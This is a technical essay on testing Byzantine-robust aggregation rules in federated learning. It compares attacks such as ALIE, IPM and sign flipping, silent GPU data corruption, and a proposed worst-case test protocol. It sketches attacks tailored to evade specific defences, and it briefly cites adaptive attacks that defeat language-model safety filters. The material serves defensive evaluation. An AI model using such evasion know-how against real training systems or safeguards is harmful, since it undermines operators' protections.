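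Al-Masri gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, so if the rule keeps seven updates, both of its results are easy to explain. The three Gaussian vectors are the obvious ones to discard, which leaves the exact average of the honest updates. ALIE's vectors look ordinary, so Multi-Krum can keep them and discard updates from honest workers with unusual data instead. The Gaussian test hides this problem with uneven data because the faulty vectors account for all three discards.

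The trimmed mean's collapse under Gaussian vectors is harder to interpret. Al-Masri does not state how many values the implementation removed from each end, but it was probably fewer than three, since removing three would have deleted all the Gaussian ones. If it removed two, one Gaussian value would have remained in a quarter of the parameters, enough to ruin training. The failure may come from the same underestimate of the number of Byzantine workers that Chen and colleagues studied, so it is poor evidence against the trimmed mean itself.

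The geometric median did almost as well as any rule under both Gaussian vectors and flipped signs, so changing the attack does not always change which rule does best. The ranking can also stay the same across datasets. Under ALIE, averaging did best on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes of photographs instead of ten), followed by the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum. The gaps varied widely, however, with the median trailing averaging by 1.4 points on MNIST, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. In this experiment, results from MNIST alone, the easiest of the three datasets, would have made a serious weakness look negligible.

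Other groups have also found plain averaging hard to beat under ALIE. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) compares aggregation rules over 18 combinations of dataset and attack and calls the classical rules "strongly attack-dependent". Averaging collapsed under several attacks but was competitive under ALIE. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan each did well in some settings and failed in others. Averaging also lost less accuracy than the three robust rules in the original ALIE experiment.

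Even two crafted attacks can lead to opposite conclusions about a defence. In the demonstration by González and colleagues mentioned earlier, the protected trimmed mean withstood the optimised version of ALIE, but accuracy suffered under two other attacks. Someone who tested only ALIE, however carefully tuned, would have missed that loss of accuracy.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports the same average prediction error for Krum, 23.8, with the same spread, under three untargeted attacks. For each random seed, Krum selected the same worker whichever attack the Byzantine worker ran, so the three attacks amounted to a single test of Krum.

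The trimmed mean and the median had been adequate against one untargeted attacker, but against two coordinated attackers they did no better than an undefended system, while Krum recovered. With only four workers, two attackers leave no honest majority, so no guarantee covers any of the three rules. Krum's recovery also depended on how the attackers coordinated. With four workers and $f = 1$, its usual formula scores each message by the distance to its nearest neighbour, so if two attackers sent identical messages, both would score zero and Krum would select their message. A different coordinated attack could therefore have reversed the ranking again.

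Some comparisons show no such reversal. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests flipped labels, ALIE, Mimic, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack of Fang and colleagues, with 10% to 40% of workers Byzantine. In supplementary experiments outside image recognition, the median and Krum were the most stable of the older methods, with accuracy around 87% to 90%, although both declined as the Byzantine share rose.

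### Simple tests in 2026

That paper also shows that some researchers have recently tested against a broad set of crafted attacks. Others still use simpler tests, although stronger attacks have been public since 2019.

Al-Masri tests FedTether against three attacks, which represent a faulty sensor or transmission, an inverted device and a sophisticated intruder (ALIE). Al-Masri acknowledges that the ALIE "attackers do not coordinate, observe other updates, or optimize against the defense", although the original attack relied on coordination. The paper leaves colluding and adaptive attackers to future work and concludes that FedTether is the only method robust across all tested attack regimes. This is accurate for the tests, but they omit the kind of attacker most likely to defeat FedTether.

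FedTether measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and reduces the weight of only the clear outliers. If it finds none, it returns the plain average. Al-Masri argues that an attacker who stays below the outlier threshold can do no more harm than an unusual honest worker, which averaging already tolerates. However, Al-Masri overlooks that the attacker can choose the direction of its update.

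With the published settings, an update keeps its full weight if its squared distance is at most 2.5 times the median, which means a distance of up to about 1.6 times the typical one. In the noisy worked example, that limit is roughly 160. If three of ten workers sent updates that far away in the direction opposite the gradient, the average would have a component of about −37 along the gradient, compared with 10 for the honest average. Colluding workers can all push the same way, while unusual honest workers differ in many directions and largely cancel out. The argument for a bound on the harm does not rule out this attack, though only an experiment could show how much of this applies to real gradients.

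*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a system for banks and hospitals. It assumes that a meaningful fraction of the workers may be compromised, which it describes as more conservative than assuming a single attacker. The number of attackers does not settle how hard a test is, however, because that also depends on what they send. Suppose, for example, that five of 20 workers multiply their update by −2. If the workers have similar data, the plain average of all 20 updates is

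$$\frac{15 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot (-2)}{20} = 0.25$$

times the honest average. It is too short but still points the right way, and a larger step size could make up much of the loss. Five workers that cooperated and kept their updates close to the honest ones would be a harder test for a robust rule.

Computing time explains only part of the preference for simple attacks. When Zhang and colleagues timed training, it took 97 times as long with Fang and colleagues' attack as with no attack, because the attack repeatedly searches for a message that Krum will select. ALIE and IPM, which don't need this search, took much less time.

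## When a weaker fault model is the right one

A test can also use an attacker that no real system will face, which may make an adequate defence look weak or lead an operator to adopt an unnecessary one. Most of the crafted attacks described above gave the attacker control of between 10% and 50% of the workers, a strong assumption for a system with millions of users.

### How many phones an attacker can control

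Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made this objection for federated learning on phones in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations at the time, so an attacker with 25% of the workers would control about 250 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* puts the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who can only falsify data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and rewrites their messages.

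Their reasons are mostly economic. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a botnet or hijack a popular app, and would then have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, while buying 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could also use the same access for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider who could reach a tenth of all devices would probably control the server as well, and no aggregation rule helps against that. The two limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from a count of compromised devices.

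They tested plain averaging at these shares on FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records) with 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round.

| Data | No attack | Falsified data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted messages, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

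The paper's FEMNIST results are inconsistent. Its evaluation section gives a loss of about 5 points for falsified data and 2 for crafted messages, but the figures above imply 2 and 10. Either way, Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice.

That conclusion depends on their choice to compare the *best* accuracy reached in any round, with and without an attack. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its message by a number such as $10^{20}$, and they acknowledge that the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one such client. On FEMNIST, the server picks an attacker in about 0.5% of rounds, so the chance of picking one at least once in 500 rounds is about 92%. Most runs therefore probably ended with a ruined model, and the reported accuracy comes from the rounds before that. An operator could recover that earlier model only by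 saving copies and testing them. With 5,000 clients per round, which they describe as possible in production, the share of rounds that include an attacker would rise to 39%.

The evidence is better for simple defences. Norm bounding, which shortens any message above a fixed length and then averages, lost less than one point at the realistic shares, as did Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending crafted messages, ten times the realistic share, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. Even with 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding on FEMNIST. For a system of this kind, a more elaborate rule may require more computation without adding protection.

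A realistic share of malicious clients also makes it easier to choose $\hat f$, the number of attackers the defence assumes. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks two or more attackers in only about one round in 800. The server could then set $\hat f = 1$ and avoid most of the accuracy loss that a larger setting causes when nobody attacks.

None of this supports testing with random vectors. Shejwalkar and colleagues reduced the number of attackers but kept the attacks strong, designing new ones for each aggregation rule. They also criticise earlier work on robust rules for relying on "very preliminary attacks".

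### StackOverflow

Khan and colleagues repeated the argument on a larger scale. They trained a language model on posts from StackOverflow, a forum for programmers, treating each of its 342,477 users as a client. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server picked 50 users and took a plain average of their updates. The attack of Fang and colleagues did serious harm when 20% of users were malicious, but an attacker would have to take over more than 60,000 people's devices to reach that share.

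The attack had no effect at low shares, but Khan and colleagues give two different thresholds. They first state that averaging was unaffected below 5%, then that the attack had no impact below 2%, so only the lower figure is safe to cite.

Plain averaging cannot have withstood *every* attack when 2% of users were malicious, because almost two thirds of rounds then include at least one malicious user, and one message of unlimited size can move an average anywhere. It probably withstood this attack because the malicious messages were moderate in size. If 2% of users send the honest average with its sign reversed, for example, the overall average keeps 96% of its length, compared with 60% when 20% of users do so. The server also used Adam, which rescales each step and so limits how far one huge message can move the model. The experiment shows that a crafted attack can be harmless at a realistic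 share of malicious users, but a server that relies on this still needs a limit on message size.

### Falsified labels

Some attackers cannot choose their messages. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) considers workers whose data carry wrong labels but who otherwise follow the protocol exactly. Its example is a secure email system whose spam filter learns from its users. Hostile users can mark spam as legitimate, but they can't alter the software that computes the gradients.

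Wrong labels can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In softmax regression, the simple classifier that Peng and colleagues analyse, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Each entry of that difference lies between −1 and 1, whatever the label.

Let $\xi$ be the greatest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and $A$ the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that same average. The share of poisoned workers is $\delta$. For a robust rule, $\rho$ plays a similar role to the earlier $\kappa$: the output is never farther from the honest average than $\rho$ times the largest honest distance. Peng and colleagues prove that, with full gradients and a smooth loss, the squared gradient at the end of training is at most

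$$10\,\rho^2\xi^2 \;\text{ for a robust rule}, \qquad 10\,\delta^2A^2 \;\text{ for the plain average,}$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

No robust rule can have $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the workers are poisoned. With one poisoned worker in ten, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is at least 0.125, so averaging has the smaller upper bound on error whenever $A$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee when poisoned gradients are hardly more unusual than honest ones, as happens when honest workers hold very different data. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error, but Peng and colleagues show that none of these rules can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $\delta^2\xi^2$, and averaging attains that order when $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size.

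They tested this with ten workers, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poisoned worker either relabelled class $y$ as $9-y$ or used the label with the lowest probability under the current model. The robust rules were the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA (which repeatedly drops the message farthest from the average) and LFighter (a defence designed for flipped labels).

With evenly divided data, almost every rule was nearly as accurate as the run without an attack. With moderately uneven data, averaging was among the best rules for neural networks, but FABA and LFighter beat it on softmax regression. When each worker held a single class, averaging did best throughout, although it too was less accurate than the run without an attack. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held the only images of its class.

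The trimmed mean failed on the neural networks when each worker held one class, and softmax regression suggests why. Only one worker has images of the digit 3, so only that worker's gradient raises the model's score for 3, while all the others lower it. That worker's value is therefore the most extreme for the parameters that produce this score, and the trimmed mean discards it. To guard against one bad worker, the rule removes the only source of information about most digits.

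In further runs, Peng and colleagues varied how unevenly the data was divided and the proportion of labels flipped. On the most uneven data, averaging did best even when the poisoned worker flipped every label. On data divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it did best as long as the worker flipped no more than 70% of labels.

These results do not extend to workers that can alter their messages, because $A$ is then unbounded. Averaging is also not always safe against wrong labels, since it lost far more accuracy than the median in the label-flipping test by Yin and colleagues.

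### What faulty hardware sends

The definition of a Byzantine worker also covers accidents. Recent measurements from large training runs make it possible to check whether random vectors are a good model for such accidents. The measurements are of *silent data corruption*, in which a chip returns a wrong result without any error signal.

Such faults are rare but regular. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed to them six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, 5.5% of the total. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13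 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, so a test in which a third of the workers are faulty is far from normal operation.

The errors are usually much smaller than the random vectors in published tests. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. The largest error in a gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length, whereas a random vector in the worked example is 200 times as long as an honest message. Individual values inside the computation could still be wrong by very large factors. Errors also came in bursts, and one machine produced none until step 450.

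Small errors sometimes did harm. In pre-training, the loss on the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy one, while the parameters drifted apart. In fine-tuning on a question-answering task, the loss jumped suddenly on three machines. Two recovered, but on the third the jump came near the end of training and left a model with zero accuracy. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an article in *IEEE Micro*, reports that the harm correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

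Some faults do produce very large gradients. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training small language models. Most flips left the final loss close to normal. A few of those in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$, or to infinity. Others produced NaN, the code for an undefined number. A limit on length would catch the large values, as it catches large random vectors. But a single NaN turns an average into NaN, and a Gaussian test never contains one.

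The pattern of wrong values is not Gaussian either. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Zeros made up 50.7% of them, and infinities and NaNs only 1.0%. The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every second or sixteenth position. The share of zeros may be specific to the set-up, because the output memory started at zero and many faults prevented the GPU from writing to it. In a real run, that memory might hold old results instead.

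A robust rule can be very sensitive to zeros and regular spacing in a faulty message. Suppose one of the fifty workers in the worked example returns 0 for every second parameter. With $f = 1$, its message scores about $70d$, compared with $93d$ for an honest one. Krum therefore selects it in every round, as it did the small random vectors described earlier, and half the parameters never train. Plain averaging would lose only 2% of the signal for those parameters. In a test with large Gaussian vectors, Krum would have done better than averaging.

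Real errors also repeat. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found were permanent defects that recurred on the same GPUs, though not on every run. They repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw only three different wrong results: a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, and infinity. Independent random errors cancel over many rounds, but we have no reason to expect that of errors that keep the same sign and position. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that a fault's immediate effect is a poor guide to its lasting harm. Errors in queries and keys, which determine which words a language model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest differences at the end of training.

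Robust aggregation may not be the best answer to such faults. A company that owns all its machines can repeat a suspicious computation and compare the results bit by bit, which a server can't do with private data on phones. Lei and colleagues' detection system works this way and slowed training by 0.86%. Multi-Krum slowed it by 19% in the AggregaThor experiments, though on a very different system.

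### Few attackers and related accidents

A small share of attackers is reassuring only if no single worker matters much. In a collaboration of four hospitals, a single attacker makes up 25% of the workers. In Malkani's study, one centre held more than half of the skin images. In a network without a server, if one of a node's three neighbours is Byzantine, a third of the node's incoming messages are bad, however large the network is.

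Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted messages impractical in collaborations between banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain the software, and an intruder would have to stay hidden throughout training. These are good reasons to think an attack is unlikely, but the researchers did not test what an attack would do in this setting. For phones, they assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. Without reliable checks on devices, an attacker can create clients without buying or breaking into a phone for each one, and the estimate of 0.01% no longer applies.

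Accidents may also be less independent than their rarity suggests. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that 40% of the faults appeared about a year after deployment, which they attribute to ageing. GPUs installed together and running the same work will tend to age together. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that heavy training loads can activate hidden defects that factory tests miss. Counts of defective devices do not show whether several GPUs often fail in the same run, or whether their errors then point the same way. A software bug shared by every worker would be worse, because it would leave no honest majority.

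Artificial tests often miss even accidental faults. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular data. The team now replays the exact training step that went wrong.

### Naming the fault model

A weaker fault model is often the right choice, provided that the claim is limited to the faults tested. The operator of a phone network can reasonably test against 0.1% of clients sending crafted messages, and an email provider can test against users who mislabel spam. A data centre operator can test against zeros, repeated errors and NaNs from one machine. Each of these tests supports a useful claim about a particular system, but none shows that an aggregation rule is Byzantine-robust.

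The claim has to state which workers may fail, how many, and what they sent in the test. The neural-network experiment with BRIDGE, for example, supports the claim that the method kept most of the benefit of cooperation when one node in ten broadcast independent random values. Calling this result evidence of tolerance to hardware faults would overstate it, because measured hardware faults look different from independent random values.

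## A stronger test protocol

A test can stay simple if it is only meant to support a claim about particular faults, but testing Byzantine robustness requires a serious attempt to break the aggregation rule. The steps below do this, and each prevents a particular error.

1. Write down the attack model, the claim and the pass mark before any run. Otherwise the claim can grow once the results are in.
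2. Fix the defence's settings before running any attack. Otherwise the experimenter fits the defence to the attacks in the test, and a real attacker may use others.
3. Run three controls: plain averaging under the same attack, a simple limit on message length, and an ideal run without the Byzantine workers. Otherwise a weak attack can make any defence look strong.
4. Run several published attacks and tune the strength of each one against the rule. A strength copied from another paper may be harmless here.
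5. Design one attack against this particular defence. Published attacks can miss a weakness that only this rule has.
6. Vary the number of Byzantine workers, the number the defence assumes, the heterogeneity, the dataset and the random seed. A single setting may happen to suit the defence.
7. Score the defence by its worst result and publish all the others. An average can hide a collapse.

### The claim and the settings

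A testable claim for BRIDGE would be that, on evenly divided MNIST data, the honest nodes reach at least 87% accuracy when any ten of the 100 nodes may send any model to any neighbour. At 87%, the honest nodes would keep half of the 5.5 points they gained by cooperating instead of training alone. The attack model should also assume that the attackers know the rule and its settings, since anyone can read a published method. An operator who relies on keeping the rule or its settings secret should state that assumption.

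Malkani's hospital study shows how to fix the settings in advance. Malkani wrote rules for choosing the learning rate, the number of rounds and the clipping radius using a tenth of the training data, set aside for this purpose, and recorded the rules in dated commits to the code. Two of the rules needed changes. For instance, one gave a learning rate for the skin images at which accuracy never levelled off. Malkani published the changes as dated amendments, so readers can see what changed and when.

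### Three controls

Running plain averaging under the same attack shows whether the attack harms training when there is no defence. If averaging still works, the attack may be too weak to test anything, or it may target robust rules, as ALIE does. Running the attack on a rule it reliably breaks, such as Krum for ALIE, distinguishes the two cases.

Attack code needs this check because it can fail without an error message. Malkani found that with one attacker among four or six hospitals, the original ALIE formula gives $z = 0$. The attacker then sends the average of all the updates, which does no harm. The formula gives the same result for one attacker among any even number of workers, so a standard ALIE test of BRIDGE's ten-node neural network would contain no attack.

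For the second control, the server shortens every message longer than, say, twice the typical honest length and then averages. If this does as well as the new defence, the test gives no reason to prefer the new defence. This will usually happen when the faulty messages are large Gaussian vectors. In a network without a server, the limit should apply to the difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own.

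The ideal run leaves out the Byzantine workers and trains with the rest. With plain averaging, it gives a reference level for what a defence can hope to reach. With the defence switched on, it separates lost data from attack damage, as in the hospital study:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{lost data}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{removed}}}_{\text{effect of the attack}}$$

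Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy when all workers are honest, and $A_{\text{removed}}$ is the accuracy when the Byzantine ones are absent.

The runs should otherwise be identical. In Malkani's controls, an excluded hospital still draws its batch numbers from the shared random number generator, so the other hospitals train on the same batches as before. The Gaussian attack changed those batches because it drew its noise from the same generator. Using a separate generator for the attack would prevent this. Malkani also left ALIE out of the comparison because the ALIE vector included the attacker's own honest update, which restored some of the missing data and distorted the measured effect by up to 24.9 points.

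### Tuning the strength of an attack

A test should include the strongest attacks that are possible with the knowledge the attack model gives the attacker. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lists what each attacker needs to know.

Most crafted attacks have a strength setting $\tau$. With $\bar v$ as the honest average and $\mathcal{T}$ as the set of strengths to try, the search that González and colleagues built into ByzFL chooses

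$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \; \big\lVert F\big(v_1, \dots, v_{n-f},\, b(\tau), \dots, b(\tau)\big) - \bar v \big\rVert$$

The $f$ Byzantine workers all send $b(\tau)$, which is $-\tau \bar v$ for IPM and $\bar v$ plus $\tau$ standard deviations for ALIE. The search repeats the aggregation for each value of $\tau$ but reuses the honest workers' gradients.

Distance from the honest average is a poor measure of harm when gradients are noisy. In the worked example with 50 workers, the honest average has length 19, and a single honest message lies about 99 away from it. Suppose the search tries IPM against Krum at strengths 0.1, 1 and 20. At strength 1, Krum selects the reversed average, which is 38 from the honest one. At strength 20, Krum rejects the attack and returns an honest message at distance 99. A search that maximises distance therefore picks 20, the only harmless strength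 of the three. A search that minimises the inner product $\langle \bar v, F\rangle$ would pick 1, where the product is −363, compared with an average of +363 at strength 20.

The search also optimises each round separately. A positive and a negative ALIE shift move the median by about the same distance, so if the candidate set contains both signs, the search may switch between them from round to round and the errors will partly cancel. When Özfatura and colleagues alternated the sign on purpose, training under ALIE converged normally. It is better to keep the sign fixed, run complete training at a few strengths and choose the strength with the lowest final accuracy. If that strength lies at the edge of the range, the experimenter should widen the range.

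The variance of random vectors needs tuning as well. Zhang and colleagues write that a larger variance makes the Gaussian attack stronger, which holds for plain averaging but not always for Krum. In the worked example, Krum rejected random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 but failed when the standard deviation was 0.5.

### An attack designed for the defence

To design an adaptive attack, the experimenter starts from the quantity that the defence uses to judge messages, such as a distance or a rank, and searches for the message that does the most harm while keeping that quantity acceptable. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for filters that block harmful requests to language models, using an attack that optimises the quantity each filter computes. The attacker knows the defence in all of the paper's results except those for one defence, where such an attack was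 too resource-intensive. The paper identifies that exception, and tests of aggregation rules should likewise identify any defence that was not attacked this way.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the language-model defences it tested, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero. It argues that defences should be tested against the strongest attacker, with no artificial limit on computation. Every team has a limited budget, so its paper should state how many attack designs and strengths it tried.

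For some aggregation rules, a mathematical solution can replace part of the search. For example, a test of BRIDGE can use the exact solution that Fang and colleagues found for the trimmed mean.

### Numbers, data and seeds

Testing at only one value of $f$ can be misleading. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* tested bucketing with 20 workers under IPM. The rules withstood at least six Byzantine workers without bucketing, but failed with more than four when bucketing was used. In the same paper's tests with six Byzantine workers, averaging each message with its nearest neighbours helped several rules when the data were moderately uneven, but they failed when the data were very uneven.

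The runs should include $f = 0$ with the defence switched on, the largest $f$ in the claim, and a larger $f$ than the defence is set to handle. The last case matters because underestimating the number of faulty workers by one was enough to ruin training in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

Even crafted attacks may not reveal differences between rules when the data are evenly divided. In the *ProDiGy* experiments on CIFAR-10, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and the proposed rule all had worst-case accuracies of about 80% with FedAvg and evenly divided data. When the data were very uneven, the accuracy of the older rules often collapsed.

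A test needs several seeds because training under attack often either succeeds or collapses. In the truncated-quadratic paper, one rule averaged 32% under IPM with a standard deviation of 47 points. Some of its runs must have trained well while others failed, so the average doesn't describe any of them. Reporting the result for each seed would show this split. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each worker and each class as well.

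### Scoring by the worst case

ByzFL takes the best accuracy in any round under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and $T$ rounds, the score is

$$W = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \max_{t \le T} \; \text{accuracy}(a, t)$$

The table below uses invented numbers to show why the minimum matters.

| Rule (invented) | Random vectors | Flipped signs | Tuned ALIE | Adaptive attack | Average | Worst |
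|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 89% | 88% | 35% | 75.5% | 35% |
| B | 74% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 71% | 68% |

Rule A does better on average, but rule B does better in the worst case. Comparing rules by their average makes sense for accidental faults if the operator knows how often each kind occurs. An attacker who can choose will use the adaptive attack every time, so rule B is safer against attackers.

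Real results can reverse more sharply. The next table gives MNIST accuracies for six of the seven rules in the truncated-quadratic paper. Five of the 20 workers are Byzantine, and the data is divided unevenly. The Huber rule limits the pull of distant messages, much as centred clipping does. The truncated-quadratic rule, which the paper proposes, ignores them.

| Rule | Gaussian vectors | Worst of six attacks | Most harmful attack |
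|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 96.7% | 9.8% | bit flipping |
| Geometric median | 96.5% | 21.6% | bit flipping |
| Truncated quadratic | 96.2% | 95.0% | ALIE |
| Krum | 95.8% | 12.6% | bit flipping |
| Median | 94.9% | 88.1% | IPM |
| Trimmed mean | 94.3% | 87.9% | IPM |

The Huber rule ranks first under Gaussian vectors but last in the worst case. The median and the trimmed mean rank in the bottom two under Gaussian vectors but second and third in the worst case. None of the six attacks was designed against the truncated-quadratic rule, so its 95% could be much lower under an adaptive attack.

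Apart from random variation between runs, the ByzFL score can only overstate the true worst-case accuracy, because an attack outside the set may do more harm. Adding an attack to the set can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from papers that use different sets of attacks aren't directly comparable.

Reporting accuracy from the best round further overstates how well a defence works. Suppose rule B reached 68% in round 50 under the adaptive attack, then fell to 12% by round 500. ByzFL would record 68%, because it picks the round with the highest accuracy on the test data. An operator without labelled data could not identify that round and might deploy the final model instead. Malkani avoids this problem by averaging the last three evaluations of each run.

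Random variation has the opposite effect and lowers the minimum. If six attacks are equally harmful and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of the six will be nearly 4 points too low on average. The solution is to find the worst attack with one set of seeds and then measure its damage with new ones.

Papers should also print every result behind a worst-case score. In the CIFAR-10 results of the truncated-quadratic paper, five of the 21 worst-case figures are higher than the lowest accuracy in their own row, in one case by 15 points.

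### BRIDGE's 100-node test again

In this test, Yang and Bajwa ran BRIDGE only with ten nodes sending random vectors. The table lists the runs needed to make it a test of Byzantine robustness. The protocol should also specify the mean and size of the random vectors.

| Run to add | If accuracy stays high | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE, all 100 nodes honest | Trimming costs little | Trimming explains part of the gap to plain averaging |
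| Plain averaging and BRIDGE on the 90 honest nodes | Ten nodes' data hardly matter | Missing data explains part of the gap |
| Length limit and averaging, random vectors | Random vectors give no reason to prefer BRIDGE | Trimming stops faults that a simple limit lets through |
| BRIDGE, ten nodes always push uphill | The claim survives the known worst single message | Below 87% the claim fails, and below 84.3% nodes do better alone |
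| BRIDGE, ten nodes push different neighbours in different directions | Honest nodes still agree | The attack works by splitting the network |
| BRIDGE, uneven data, with and without the attack | The claim can extend beyond identical data | If it falls without an attack, trimming is removing rare digits |
| BRIDGE set for ten, 15 nodes attack | The method has some margin | The operator needs a reliable upper limit on $f$ |

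BRIDGE came within 0.5 points of fault-free averaging, but one run of each can't show where that gap comes from. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points, not counting variation between seeds.

A rough calculation suggests that BRIDGE would survive the uphill attack on evenly divided data. A typical node has about 50 neighbours, five of them Byzantine, and BRIDGE trims ten values at each end. If all five Byzantine values are at the top, trimming removes them along with five honest values from the top and ten from the bottom. For normally distributed values, this raises the average by about 0.16 honest standard deviations per exchange.

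In a network this dense, honest models differ mainly by their latest gradient step. The attack and the gradient therefore balance where the average gradient is about 0.16 times the typical difference between one node's gradient and the average. A node training alone stops where the average gradient is as large as that difference, so the attack causes about a sixth as much error. Near a minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss under attack would be about 3% of the excess loss from training alone.

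The runs with uneven data are more likely to expose a weakness. Gradients differ much more between nodes in these runs than when each node holds 600 randomly chosen images, so the same shift of 0.16 standard deviations does more harm.

The run with 15 attackers should not use random vectors. Each node is linked to each attacker with probability 0.5, so about 6% of honest nodes would have more than ten Byzantine neighbours. Huge values of the same sign from all of these neighbours would get past the trimming, but if the values were random and independent with mean zero, more than ten would very rarely have the same sign.

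### How many runs

The number of runs in tests of this kind grows quickly. The example configuration that González and colleagues provide for ByzFL has three seeds, four values of $f$, three degrees of heterogeneity, two rules and two attacks, which makes 144 runs even without the controls above.

A full test of BRIDGE might compare three methods (BRIDGE, plain averaging and the length limit) under six attacks, with three numbers of Byzantine nodes, three degrees of heterogeneity, two datasets and five seeds. That makes 1,620 attacked runs. The controls add 90 runs with all nodes honest, 180 with the Byzantine nodes removed and 30 with nodes training alone, for a total of 1,920. Tuning the attacks would require more runs. This is feasible for a linear classifier, but not for a large neural network.

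A minimum version needs 96 runs after tuning. It uses one dataset, two degrees of heterogeneity, three seeds and the largest number of Byzantine nodes in the claim.

| Part of the minimum version | Runs |
|---|---|
| Three methods under random vectors, one tuned attack and one adaptive attack | 54 |
| Three methods with all nodes honest | 18 |
| BRIDGE and plain averaging without the Byzantine nodes | 12 |
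| Nodes training alone | 6 |
| BRIDGE under the adaptive attack with more attackers than it expects | 6 |

A claim based on these runs has to name the dataset. If even 96 runs are too many, a team can record the honest messages from one ordinary run and apply attacks and aggregation rules to them afterwards. ByzFL's attacks and rules can be used this way because they also work outside a training run. This method takes almost no extra computation and reveals weaknesses within a single round, but it doesn't show how the damage adds up over many rounds.

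### Guidance from other areas of machine learning

Researchers who study *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model, faced the same problem earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for testing defences against them. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the 2019 paper's checklist includes adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged. The 2026 paper also describes AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. Robust aggregation has nothing as widely accepted, and a fixed set would be harder to build because each attack has to run throughout training.

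Flaws in attack software can also create a false sense of security. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets as causes. Its benchmark ranks attack implementations by how close they come to the best known result. Aggregation research needs similar checks. The IPM formula printed in the truncated-quadratic paper gives a vector pointing in the same direction as the honest average, perhaps because of a misprint. Measuring the inner product of the two vectors during a run would show whether the code has the same error.

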